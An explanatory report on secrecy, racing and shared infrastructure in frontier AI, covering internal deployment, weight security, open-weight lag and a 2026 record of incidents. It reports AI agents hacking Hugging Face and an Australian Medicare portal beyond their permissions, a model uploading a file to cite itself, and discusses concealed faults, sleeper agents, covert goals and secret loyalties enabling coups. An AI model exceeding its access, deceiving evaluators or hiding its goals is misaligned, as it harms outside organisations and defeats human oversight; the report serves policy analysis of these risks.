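# Secrecy, Racing and Shared Infrastructure in Frontier AI Development

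## What is being compared?

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, do this work in competition with one another and largely out of public sight. Some governments and researchers would rather do part of it jointly, as countries already do with particle accelerators and some satellites. Whether that would be safer depends on what developers hide or share, and with whom.

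### Models, weights and the value of being first

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of work, from drafting a letter to writing software. Its developer trains it by running very large amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time, so models lose the label as better ones arrive. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) likewise defines frontier models as those at or near the state of the art.

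The best-known developers are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of their leading models are closed, meaning that the weights stay on company servers and customers pay to send questions and receive answers. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

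AI companies often use a new model internally before releasing it to customers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment and define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a reporter that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Few such cases are known, because companies publish little about what they run internally and the law seldom requires them to. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties begin only when a developer releases a system to outsiders.

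Companies hurry partly for ordinary economic reasons. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate of $40 million for training GPT-4, against a few cents for answering one query. With costs like these, the company with the best model can serve a whole market at little extra expense, and second place is worth much less. Automating AI research offers a larger advantage. A model that can do the work of AI researchers helps its owner build a better model, which then does the research faster still, so the owner's lead keeps growing. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Selling access to such a model could then look like a mistake, since rivals could buy it too.

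Politicians reason in a similar way about countries. President Trump has insisted that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. The extreme form of this idea is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

These are only expectations, and there are reasons to doubt them. The gap between open and closed models has been less than a year, which suggests that leads have been short so far, although this comparison leaves out whatever companies were keeping in-house. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not give a state a reliable first strike against a well-prepared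 nuclear power. AGI means roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Fearon's reasons are that nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements or other ways of delivering its weapons.

### Secrecy, racing and sharing

The argument over how to develop AI mixes up several things that can occur separately.

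Secrecy means withholding information about AI development, but the term is vague unless we specify what is withheld and from whom. A developer can hide its weights, its training methods, the level of capability it has reached, or its evidence on whether a model is safe. It can hide them from rivals, governments, the public or its own staff. For example, a company might keep its weights from everyone but publish detailed test results. It might also brief a government agency on a new model without telling the public anything. Stix and colleagues recommend similarly selective disclosure for the most advanced internal systems. Companies would share information about capabilities, test results and safety measures with relevant agencies and cleared employees, and would restrict use of the system to staff who need it.

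Companies also have different motives for the two kinds of secrecy. They hide weights to prevent theft, and capability levels to protect a lead or conceal the lack of one. Even if a company secures its weights, others may still reproduce its model's abilities through "distillation", which usually means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. American officials and companies accuse China of doing this on a large scale. Business Standard reported that Beijing rejects the accusation.

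Race dynamics are incentives that lead each developer to trade safety for speed because a rival may be first. They can affect developers even when no one mentions a race. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that companies already cut corners on safety and security under this pressure.

Race framing, by contrast, means describing AI development as a contest with a winner, whether or not the incentives are those of a race. Google cofounder Sergey Brin used this framing when he wrote of "the final race to AGI" in a leaked memo. The word "race" can refer to many different contests. The editors of the essay collection did not require contributors to use one definition of racing, and they cite an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone. A contest for customers and a contest for a new weapon have different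 prizes and different consequences for the loser.

Shared infrastructure consists of AI systems, or the computing power behind them, that several parties jointly own, use or govern. Those verbs describe quite different bargains:

- Parties that pool computing power may still train separate models on it.
- Parties with shared access can all use a model, even if only one of them owns it.
- Joint owners decide together what to build and who gets the results.
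- Shared oversight leaves the building to competitors and has a common body set rules or carry out inspections.

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for shared oversight of frontier AI through mandatory testing and a possible international body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

### A grid of four arrangements

Developers can work together or separately, and either way, outsiders may or may not be able to see or use the result. These two distinctions give four arrangements, each with a real or proposed example.

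| | Closed to outsiders | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals work separately | OpenAI's GPT-4, in-house for six months before release | Mistral's open-weight model of October 2026 |
| Several parties build or govern together | A proposed "AI cartel" of leading states and companies | The European Future AI Initiative, launched in December 2026 |

Mistral, a Paris company, shows that a developer can give away its model weights and still compete with its rivals. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that in October 2026 Mistral unveiled a model that it said could challenge its competitors, and set 27 October as the date for publishing the weights.

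The closed joint arrangement is the hardest to illustrate. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose that leading states and companies form a selective club. Its members would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, so that others could tell military AI from civilian AI. Companies would join partly to avoid being shut out of lucrative markets. Members would share oversight but continue to build their own models. Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with AI supply chains, already exists and restricts its membership. The State Department has said that countries cannot be trusted partners in it while they engage substantively in initiatives with a competing vision. But Pax Silica covers chips, minerals and manufacturing, and does not build models.

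Europe now has an example of the open joint arrangement. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory "based on open science". Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years. The governments plan to add 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 graphics processors running continuously.

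EFAI's openness is still unsettled. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* noted that the launch statement fixed no licences for the laboratory's results, models or weights. If the founders choose restrictive licences, EFAI will be closer to the closed side of the grid.

Cooperation doesn't stop people from describing AI development as a race, either. At the close of the Paris conference, President Macron told European leaders that "we want to win this race", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

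### Four tests of stability

Writers on international security generally use "stability" to mean the absence of conflict between states, and most of the essays by Kreps and colleagues use it this way. For AI the term needs a wider meaning, because a disaster could happen without any conflict. Four tests cover this wider meaning: the chance of a catastrophic accident, the chance of conflict or sabotage, how far power concentrates, and whether the arrangement lasts.

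Among possible accidents, researchers worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct them. Stix and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A company uses a model to automate its own research without realising that the model is covertly pursuing other goals, and the model gains access and resources as it helps to build its successors. An arrangement does badly on this test if it leaves developers too little time to check their systems or too few people able to notice problems.

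Conflict could start if a government expects a rival to gain an overwhelming advantage and attacks first. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a mistaken belief could be enough to prompt an attack. His list of possible attacks includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, any of which might stay covert.

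Such conflicts can arise even when nobody wants them. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel threatened and respond in kind. The problem is worst when defensive and offensive preparations look alike, and Vaynman and Volpe observe that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Mueller lists concealing AI facilities among the measures that could deter an attack, but a rival that can no longer see a facility may assume the worst about it.

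The dispute over chips has some features of a security dilemma. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing sees an American attempt at monopoly. When Washington tightened its chip restrictions in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In a strict security dilemma, both sides mainly want to be safe. If either wants dominance, reassurance will not end the dispute, and outsiders cannot easily tell what each side wants.

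Concentration of power depends on how much economic, political or military control a few actors hold, and whether anyone else can check it. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could build up such power through internal deployment without outsiders noticing, and that this could harm democratic institutions. A joint project can also concentrate power. If it became the only developer of advanced AI, its members would have no outside competitor to restrain them.

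The last test is durability. An arrangement that works well for a year and then breaks up may leave its former partners racing again, each with what it learned from the others. Membership alone can strain an arrangement. Kazakhstan's AI minister visited Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he was in Shanghai to make his country a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. The State Department's rule on trusted partners makes it hard to belong to both.

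Doing well on one test can mean doing badly on another. A single worldwide project would have no rivals, which might lower the risk of a preventive attack, but it would concentrate power more than any competition does.

### The position in December 2026

Competing private companies still build the frontier models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) judges that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone. The United States and China compete but also talk to each other. In the week that the United States tightened its chip restrictions, Trump and Xi agreed, according to Bessent in AsiaOne, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two governments have also agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, though experts who spoke to the US broadcaster VOA did not expect technological cooperation. No joint project is known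 to have trained a frontier model. The closest is EFAI, which Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes as a joint laboratory for frontier models. But its founders want to look beyond today's language models to subjects such as simulation and models of the physical world. They have not yet chosen its management, and operations should start in the second quarter of 2027.

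## What does secrecy do to safety and to power inside a project?

When a company keeps its best model in-house, most of the people who might find its faults can't examine it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a forecasting group, criticized this practice in April 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He argues that building such a system in secret makes its developers more likely to lose control of it, and that if they do keep control, secrecy leaves a handful of people with far too much power.

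### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually have a frontier capability for three to nine months before they announce it publicly. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to extend that period and use the system to automate their own research and build better systems. They would fear that an announcement might cause a public backlash, make rivals work harder to catch up, or lead the government to shut them down. Secrecy would also be easier to keep than in earlier secret projects at technology companies, because fewer employees need to know about a project when AI does much of the research.

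Secrecy would leave very few people able to check whether the system was safe. Kokotajlo expects a few dozen staff to have that job, and an equally small group of executives and government officials to read their findings and decide which warnings to act on. Some of those decisions would be technical, such as whether to accept a staff proposal to retrain the model so that its reasoning could be monitored, which would take time and money and worsen its performance. Others would be more political, such as whose orders the system should follow if the company and the government disagree.

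The small number matters because some faults are harder to find than others. Kokotajlo distinguishes faults that a system does nothing to conceal, which developers can find and repair, from faults that lead the system to hide them. An AI with goals its developers did not intend might behave well whenever it expects a test. If it is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to company computers, a single concealed fault could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thinks hurried and largely automated research would produce at least a few such faults. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned superhuman system, one whose goals differ from the intended ones, that the people in charge believe is safe.

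If Kokotajlo is wrong about that and the system does what its owners want, the same few people could instruct it to help them take over the government. They could also ask it for something smaller, such as how to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions. Kokotajlo does not expect the White House to act as a check, because he thinks project leaders would involve the president early. A president who learned of a hidden project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had already agreed to protect it from foreign spies would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

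Kokotajlo says he is not confident in all this. His argument depends heavily on whether extra checkers would find faults that a few dozen specialists had missed, and his main support for this is an estimate that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. More people help if they bring different methods or have more time, but they help much less if nobody has a test that can expose a well-hidden fault.

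### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think that if companies announced each milestone, competition would intensify and the winner would be someone who skimped on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. He therefore thought responsible people should quietly reach AGI first.

He abandoned that view for several reasons. He now believes rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so announcements would add little. He also expects the Chinese government to learn what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does, much as Soviet spies knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Secrecy would then mostly keep out the people with a legitimate interest in the decision. He also now thinks that even the responsible people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

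He had also treated openness as all or nothing. Kokotajlo now proposes a compromise in which the public knows what the best systems can do and scientists can study them, while the weights stay locked up so that terrorists cannot get them. His proposals include:

- Once a company's models reach agreed benchmark scores, it would publish the best results its internal systems have achieved on every capability of interest.
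- It would publish and update a safety case, a document setting out why it believes its systems do not endanger the public, and invite comments.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company is still using internally.
- Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking the company first.

The same small group would still make the decisions. Kokotajlo hopes that they would hear more objections before deciding, and that seizing power would be harder if the rest of society knew what the systems could do.

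### How far ahead are the hidden models?

The three-to-nine-month figure is a guess, and so far only individual cases support it. The two already described, GPT-4 and Anthropic's early chatbot, each involved a gap of about six months. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes a third case. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had reached gold-medal level at the leading international mathematics competition, but did not plan to release it for months.

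That third case also shows why the gap is hard to define. The public already knew about the mathematics model but could not use it. Kokotajlo's argument is about the time until people learn that a capability exists, which can be much shorter than the time until they can use it. Neither period measures how much better the internal model is. To measure that, outsiders would need scores for internal and released models on the same tests at the same date, and only the companies can supply the internal scores.

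Some internal models are never released. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, described below, so a rule requiring testing before release would not have applied to it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had raised this problem eighteen months earlier. It compared pre-release testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Such tests make sense when the main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can do harm while it is still in the laboratory.

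Companies can have good reasons to hold a model back. Delaney and Acharya point out that companies use the time before release for safety testing, and they suggest also using it as an "adaptation buffer". Security firms, for instance, could use an unreleased model to find and repair software flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Less reassuringly, companies also hold models back to keep useful tools from competitors. Google's engineers, for example, have a coding assistant that was trained on the company's own data and is not available to outsiders.

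Delaney and Acharya worry most that someone will steal an internal model and that the model itself will be untrustworthy. Like Stix and colleagues, they fear what a faulty model could do while it helps to build its successors. They cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests and then misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. The experiment supports Kokotajlo's fear of concealed faults. It also slightly weakens his remedy, because ten thousand researchers running tests of that sort would have passed the models too. Outsiders would have to invent better tests, and they would at least need access to the models to do so.

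The two essays disagree about who should be told the secret. Delaney and Acharya want companies to tell the US government about their most capable internal systems, their uses and their security plans, and want government testers to start work earlier in development. Kokotajlo expects that government's top officials to be among those keeping the secret. Informing officials would help protect against theft and some kinds of accident, but it would do much less to prevent an abuse of power in which officials take part.

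### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined that danger at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the premise that anyone who seizes power has so far needed many other people, including soldiers who follow orders and civil servants who keep working. These people have stopped coups by refusing to cooperate. Advanced AI could replace enough of them to remove that check.

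Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could replace staff who might refuse an illegal order with an AI workforce that is loyal to them personally. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that systems that appear to serve an army or a ministry really serve one person. And a small group could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as weapons design, strategy or hacking. Secrecy makes all three easier. Outsiders cannot look for hidden loyalties in a system they may not examine, and they cannot prepare for abilities they don't know about. The paper therefore recommends audits for secret loyalties, openness about what systems can do, and access for more than one group.

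Publicity may not spread power out. In the discussion under *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one commenter argues that whoever chooses a superhuman AI's goals holds the power, whether or not the public is watching. If developers told everyone and tried to set up a democratic process, the president could take control of it, or its result could be close to random. This is a serious objection to the idea that openness is enough, but it is a weaker argument for secrecy. People can oppose a takeover only if they know about it, and courts, legislators and employees still have some power to obstruct one in its early stages.

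### The record of 2026

No company is known to have built AGI in secret, so nobody can test the whole argument. But events in 2026 offer evidence on part of it, namely whether developers notice when their internal systems misbehave and how soon they tell anyone. In a series of cases, AI agents (models that operate computers to carry out tasks) reached systems outside the laboratory without permission.

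| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | First public account | Delay from event to public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: file uploaded to the internet | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April 2026 | Unclear | 30 July 2026 | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google: three companies | May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
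| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 23 September 2026, by Australia's prime minister | 97 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July 2026 | 16 July 2026, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days |
| Meta: outside systems during testing | Unclear | Unclear | By 26 August 2026 | Unclear |

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent obtained both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics on Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of government messages. The agent obtained the data early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by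 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs, and emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. The public learned of it on 23 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to reporters in New York (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*).

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found out much faster because it caught the intruder itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask about the attack's effects. OpenAI apparently did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It made the connection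 on 20 July and published its first statement the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

The other cases are less well documented. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta acknowledged, in the weeks after that attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces Anthropic's cases to misconfigured tests going back to April. The evidence for Google's case is a brief account on a Ukrainian news page, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, which dates the event to May and calls it the first of its type, a claim that Anthropic's disclosure puts in doubt.

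### Late discovery and deliberate withholding

A company may report an incident late because it hid it or because it did not know about it, and the Medicare case involved both. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from the event to the email, about 55 of them before OpenAI had the incident on file. OpenAI attributed the other 29 to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI did not know about the incident for roughly two-thirds of the delay, so a strict duty to report known incidents would have shortened only the last third.

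Nearly all of the delay in telling Hugging Face came from late discovery, since OpenAI informed the company on the day it made the connection. But OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. According to its August technical report, an internal team noticed on 26 May that an agent had gained internet access it should not have had. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and repaired some weaknesses. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of its incident response had not understood how extensively the agents were communicating with one another.

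This partly fits Kokotajlo's picture, because the information existed inside the company but too few of the right people saw it or understood what it meant. It also suggests that safeguards were weaker inside the company than outside. OpenAI had switched off certain protections to measure what its models could do at full strength, and it believes the monitoring it uses for public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

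In another respect the cases count against his argument, because the outsiders he wants to involve would not have seen most of this. Researchers with access to an internal model can question it, but they cannot see what thousands of copies did during training. Services Australia did not discover the breach of its own portal, and OpenAI found it only by searching its own records. Someone with access to those records would have had a better chance of noticing the breach early than many more people with access only to the model.

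Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and that company officials knew and decided not to disclose it. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI said the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it.

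On 16 September OpenAI published six further cases of unwanted behaviour. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August, so the company had known about the cases for between five and sixteen weeks. One was the file upload in the table, in which a model put a file on the internet so that it could cite it as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what appears to be the same upload to October 2025, more than seven months before its discovery. OpenAI explained the delay in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, saying "we've often waited until we could collate several instances into one report". Waiting to compile a report is a form of withholding, but a much milder one than plotting to hide dangerous abilities.

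Governments can withhold information too. Albanese's office did not hear about OpenAI's email until nine days after it arrived. Information Age also found that the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. Officials had practical reasons, since they were still checking the damage. Some proposals, such as those of Delaney and Acharya or of Stix and colleagues, would have companies brief cleared officials about internal systems. This case is a warning that those officials may keep the information secret too.

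### How much do companies disclose voluntarily?

Companies sometimes disclose embarrassing incidents unprompted, so the assumption that they hide whatever embarrasses them is too strong. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack within a day or so of working it out, and later published a 37-page technical report. It also disclosed the six September cases, though nobody outside the company is known to have been about to expose them. Anthropic reported its own models' intrusions.

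AI companies still decide what incident reports include. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to analyse the Hugging Face incident independently, and they produced 91 pages. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June fell outside that period, and the public knows about them from OpenAI's own report.

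The new reporting process that OpenAI announced with the six cases has a similar limit. Any employee can flag an incident and ask for publication, but ITPro reports that the company's technical staff make the decision. OpenAI said its first batch was not a full account of known cases. According to an email from an Australian official, OpenAI set itself deadlines of six business days for incidents ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. The Medicare notification took about twenty business days from the date by which OpenAI had documented the incident. The process did not exist then, and OpenAI might have classed the case as a major investigation, so it is not yet clear whether the deadlines will make much difference.

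The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by university researchers, is a broader measure of voluntary openness. Developers get one point for each of 100 items of information they make public, on subjects such as training data, computing power, risks and the use of their models after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

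The average score fell partly because the 2025 edition included new questions and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The differences between companies are more informative. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, although IBM does not compete to build the most capable model. The index covers the main models that companies offer to others, so we could not infer from a high score what a company was running internally.

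### What openness would cost

Some readers who shared Kokotajlo's fears objected to his proposals. One commenter under *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* expected internal scores, model access and employees speaking openly to reveal a great deal. Competitors would learn which lines of research work, and those with access to a model could copy its abilities through distillation. Investors would see proof of progress and supply more money. The commenter added that the Soviet comparison is little help here, because American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project.

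Another participant replied that helping a competitor catch up is harmful only if it leads companies to spend less on safety. It might not, and people in the industry mostly know what their rivals are doing anyway. But the public can't be sure, because without credible evidence it is easy to dismiss rumours about hidden systems as hype. A third reader thought the secret was overrated, because anyone who follows the field can guess that a company nine months ahead has systems that handle longer tasks, remember more and make fewer things up.

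These replies work better for some of the proposals than for others. A rival may already guess that a hidden model is good, but it can learn how good from a published score, and that could justify a larger investment. Forced openness could also pass knowledge from careful companies to reckless ones if careful companies tend to guard their research more closely, as the first commenter suggested they may. That commenter still thought more transparency would probably increase spending on safety, and put the chance that public pressure would reduce that spending at 2% to 20%.

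Outside researchers could misuse a model or leak what they learn about it. Kokotajlo proposes monitoring them heavily, and the doubters largely accepted that this could work for ten thousand people. One suggested limiting how much each researcher could use the model and having people, with AI help, read roughly one in a thousand conversations. That would catch someone seeking help with a biological weapon, but it would not stop a researcher from telling a friend at a rival company what the model can do.

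The measures therefore differ considerably in how much they would help competitors. An incident report, or a safety case with the technical recipes removed, gives a competitor little that would speed up its work, and Kokotajlo himself lists safety arguments among the things that do not help rivals race. Capability scores and direct access to models give away more. The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for the first two measures, since OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about faults whose disclosure would mostly have embarrassed it. They provide much less evidence on whether giving ten thousand outside researchers access to an internal model would make it safer, because no company has tried it.

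## Does secrecy keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands?

Even Kokotajlo, who wants the public to know what companies' internal models can do, would keep the weights secret. Others would also hide training methods and limit who can use the most capable models. They want to keep dangerous AI away from criminals, hostile governments and careless rivals, or at least delay those groups long enough for everyone else to prepare.

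### The case for secrecy

In 2017, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest AI research. That year, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that he expected open code and algorithms to make the last stage of an AI race closer. If everyone has the same methods, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front.

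A close race discourages caution. Suppose a finished system needs six more months of work to make it controllable. A developer with a long lead can do that work. If a rival is only weeks behind, stopping to do it means giving up the lead, perhaps to someone who will skip the work altogether. Using a safe version of a system that runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one would also mean giving up the lead. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a formal model of races in which a large lead is also better, because the leader can put resources into safety and still stay ahead.

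Bostrom thought developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals, but he was less sure they should be open about their capabilities. He worried mainly about sharing code and science in the final stages of development, since methods published many years earlier would probably have spread by then anyway.

Publication may also help the wrong developers most. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023) that even if nine in ten developers are careful, the tenth may be the most likely to build and release a dangerous system, and it can use a published method too. Publication is irreversible, whereas a company that withholds a method can still publish it later.

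Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the national-security case for secrecy in "Lock Down the Labs," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). A finished model is a large file of numbers, so anyone who copies it gets the result of all the spending and research behind it. He worries most about the theft of a model that can automate AI research, because a country that stole one could start building better systems at once, even if it had been far behind. The original owner would then feel forced to rush. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, while one or two months would leave none.

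Some capabilities are dangerous when many people have them, even if nobody is racing. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker break in. While the model stays on company servers, its developer can watch for attackers, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, stresses that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are released. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), anyone can then remove the safeguards, share copies and run them unmonitored.

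The two years since Aschenbrenner wrote have not settled whether he was right. He expected American companies to pull years ahead if they kept their methods secret, but warned that without much better security they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, with the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, still only months behind. The small gap is consistent with leaked secrets, but also with Chinese developers imitating American models or working out the methods themselves.

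### Four ways to lose a lead

Secrecy works best against theft of weights, because a company can control who has access to the file. But stopping a determined state this way is hard. Aschenbrenner reported in 2024 that Google DeepMind, possibly the best protected of the leading developers, rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offered some chance of stopping the most capable states. He thinks reaching that standard would take data centres cut off from outside networks, strict vetting of staff and help from the government.

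The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, is working on state-proof security. One of its leaders said in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that the group wants American companies to have the option of "security level 5" within three years. *Implications of the AI security gap* warns that such security would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. Lesser protection is still worth having, since it can keep out thieves with fewer resources than a major intelligence service.

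Leaks of ideas are harder to stop, because people carry ideas in their heads. Aschenbrenner estimated that stealing the leading companies' methods could be as useful to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He believed thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, but perhaps only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He therefore thought companies could protect the secrets, as some trading firms protect strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour.

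How much a spy can pass on depends on the kind of knowledge. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on Soviet atomic spying to argue that simple, abstract ideas are the easiest to pass on. A spy can also pass on detailed engineering by copying enough documents. A good researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying is much harder to write down. If progress comes mostly from building larger models with known techniques, there may be few abstract ideas worth stealing, and a rival's main problem will be getting enough computing power.

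The third route is to imitate a model's outputs, including through the distillation described earlier, which works even if the weights are secret. The company can screen its customers or restrict how they use the model, but this loses sales and hinders honest researchers. Anthropic had a policy that let its model silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski recounts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that researchers objected to the lack of warning and Anthropic reversed course.

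No security measure can prevent independent rediscovery. Competitors can read the same older research and try similar experiments, and they learn where to look when they hear that something has worked. Wasil and colleagues think the release of GPT-3 in 2020 probably helped others build similar models, partly because of the publicity. A company could delay rediscovery by hiding its success as well, but it would then be running the kind of hidden project Kokotajlo warned about.

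### How long does it take others to catch up?

The usual measure is the open-weight lag, the number of months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well. The lag measures how long a given level of ability stays exclusive to closed models, not how long the open model will need to reach today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of ability, matching a closed model released 3.4 months before it, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

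The research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into an index, put the average lag at three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months since January. AISI looked only at cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises Epoch's newer cyber estimate.

| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average | About 3 months |
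| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General ability on another index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two types of test. On 70 short tasks, for skill levels from beginner to ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has fewer such simulations, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

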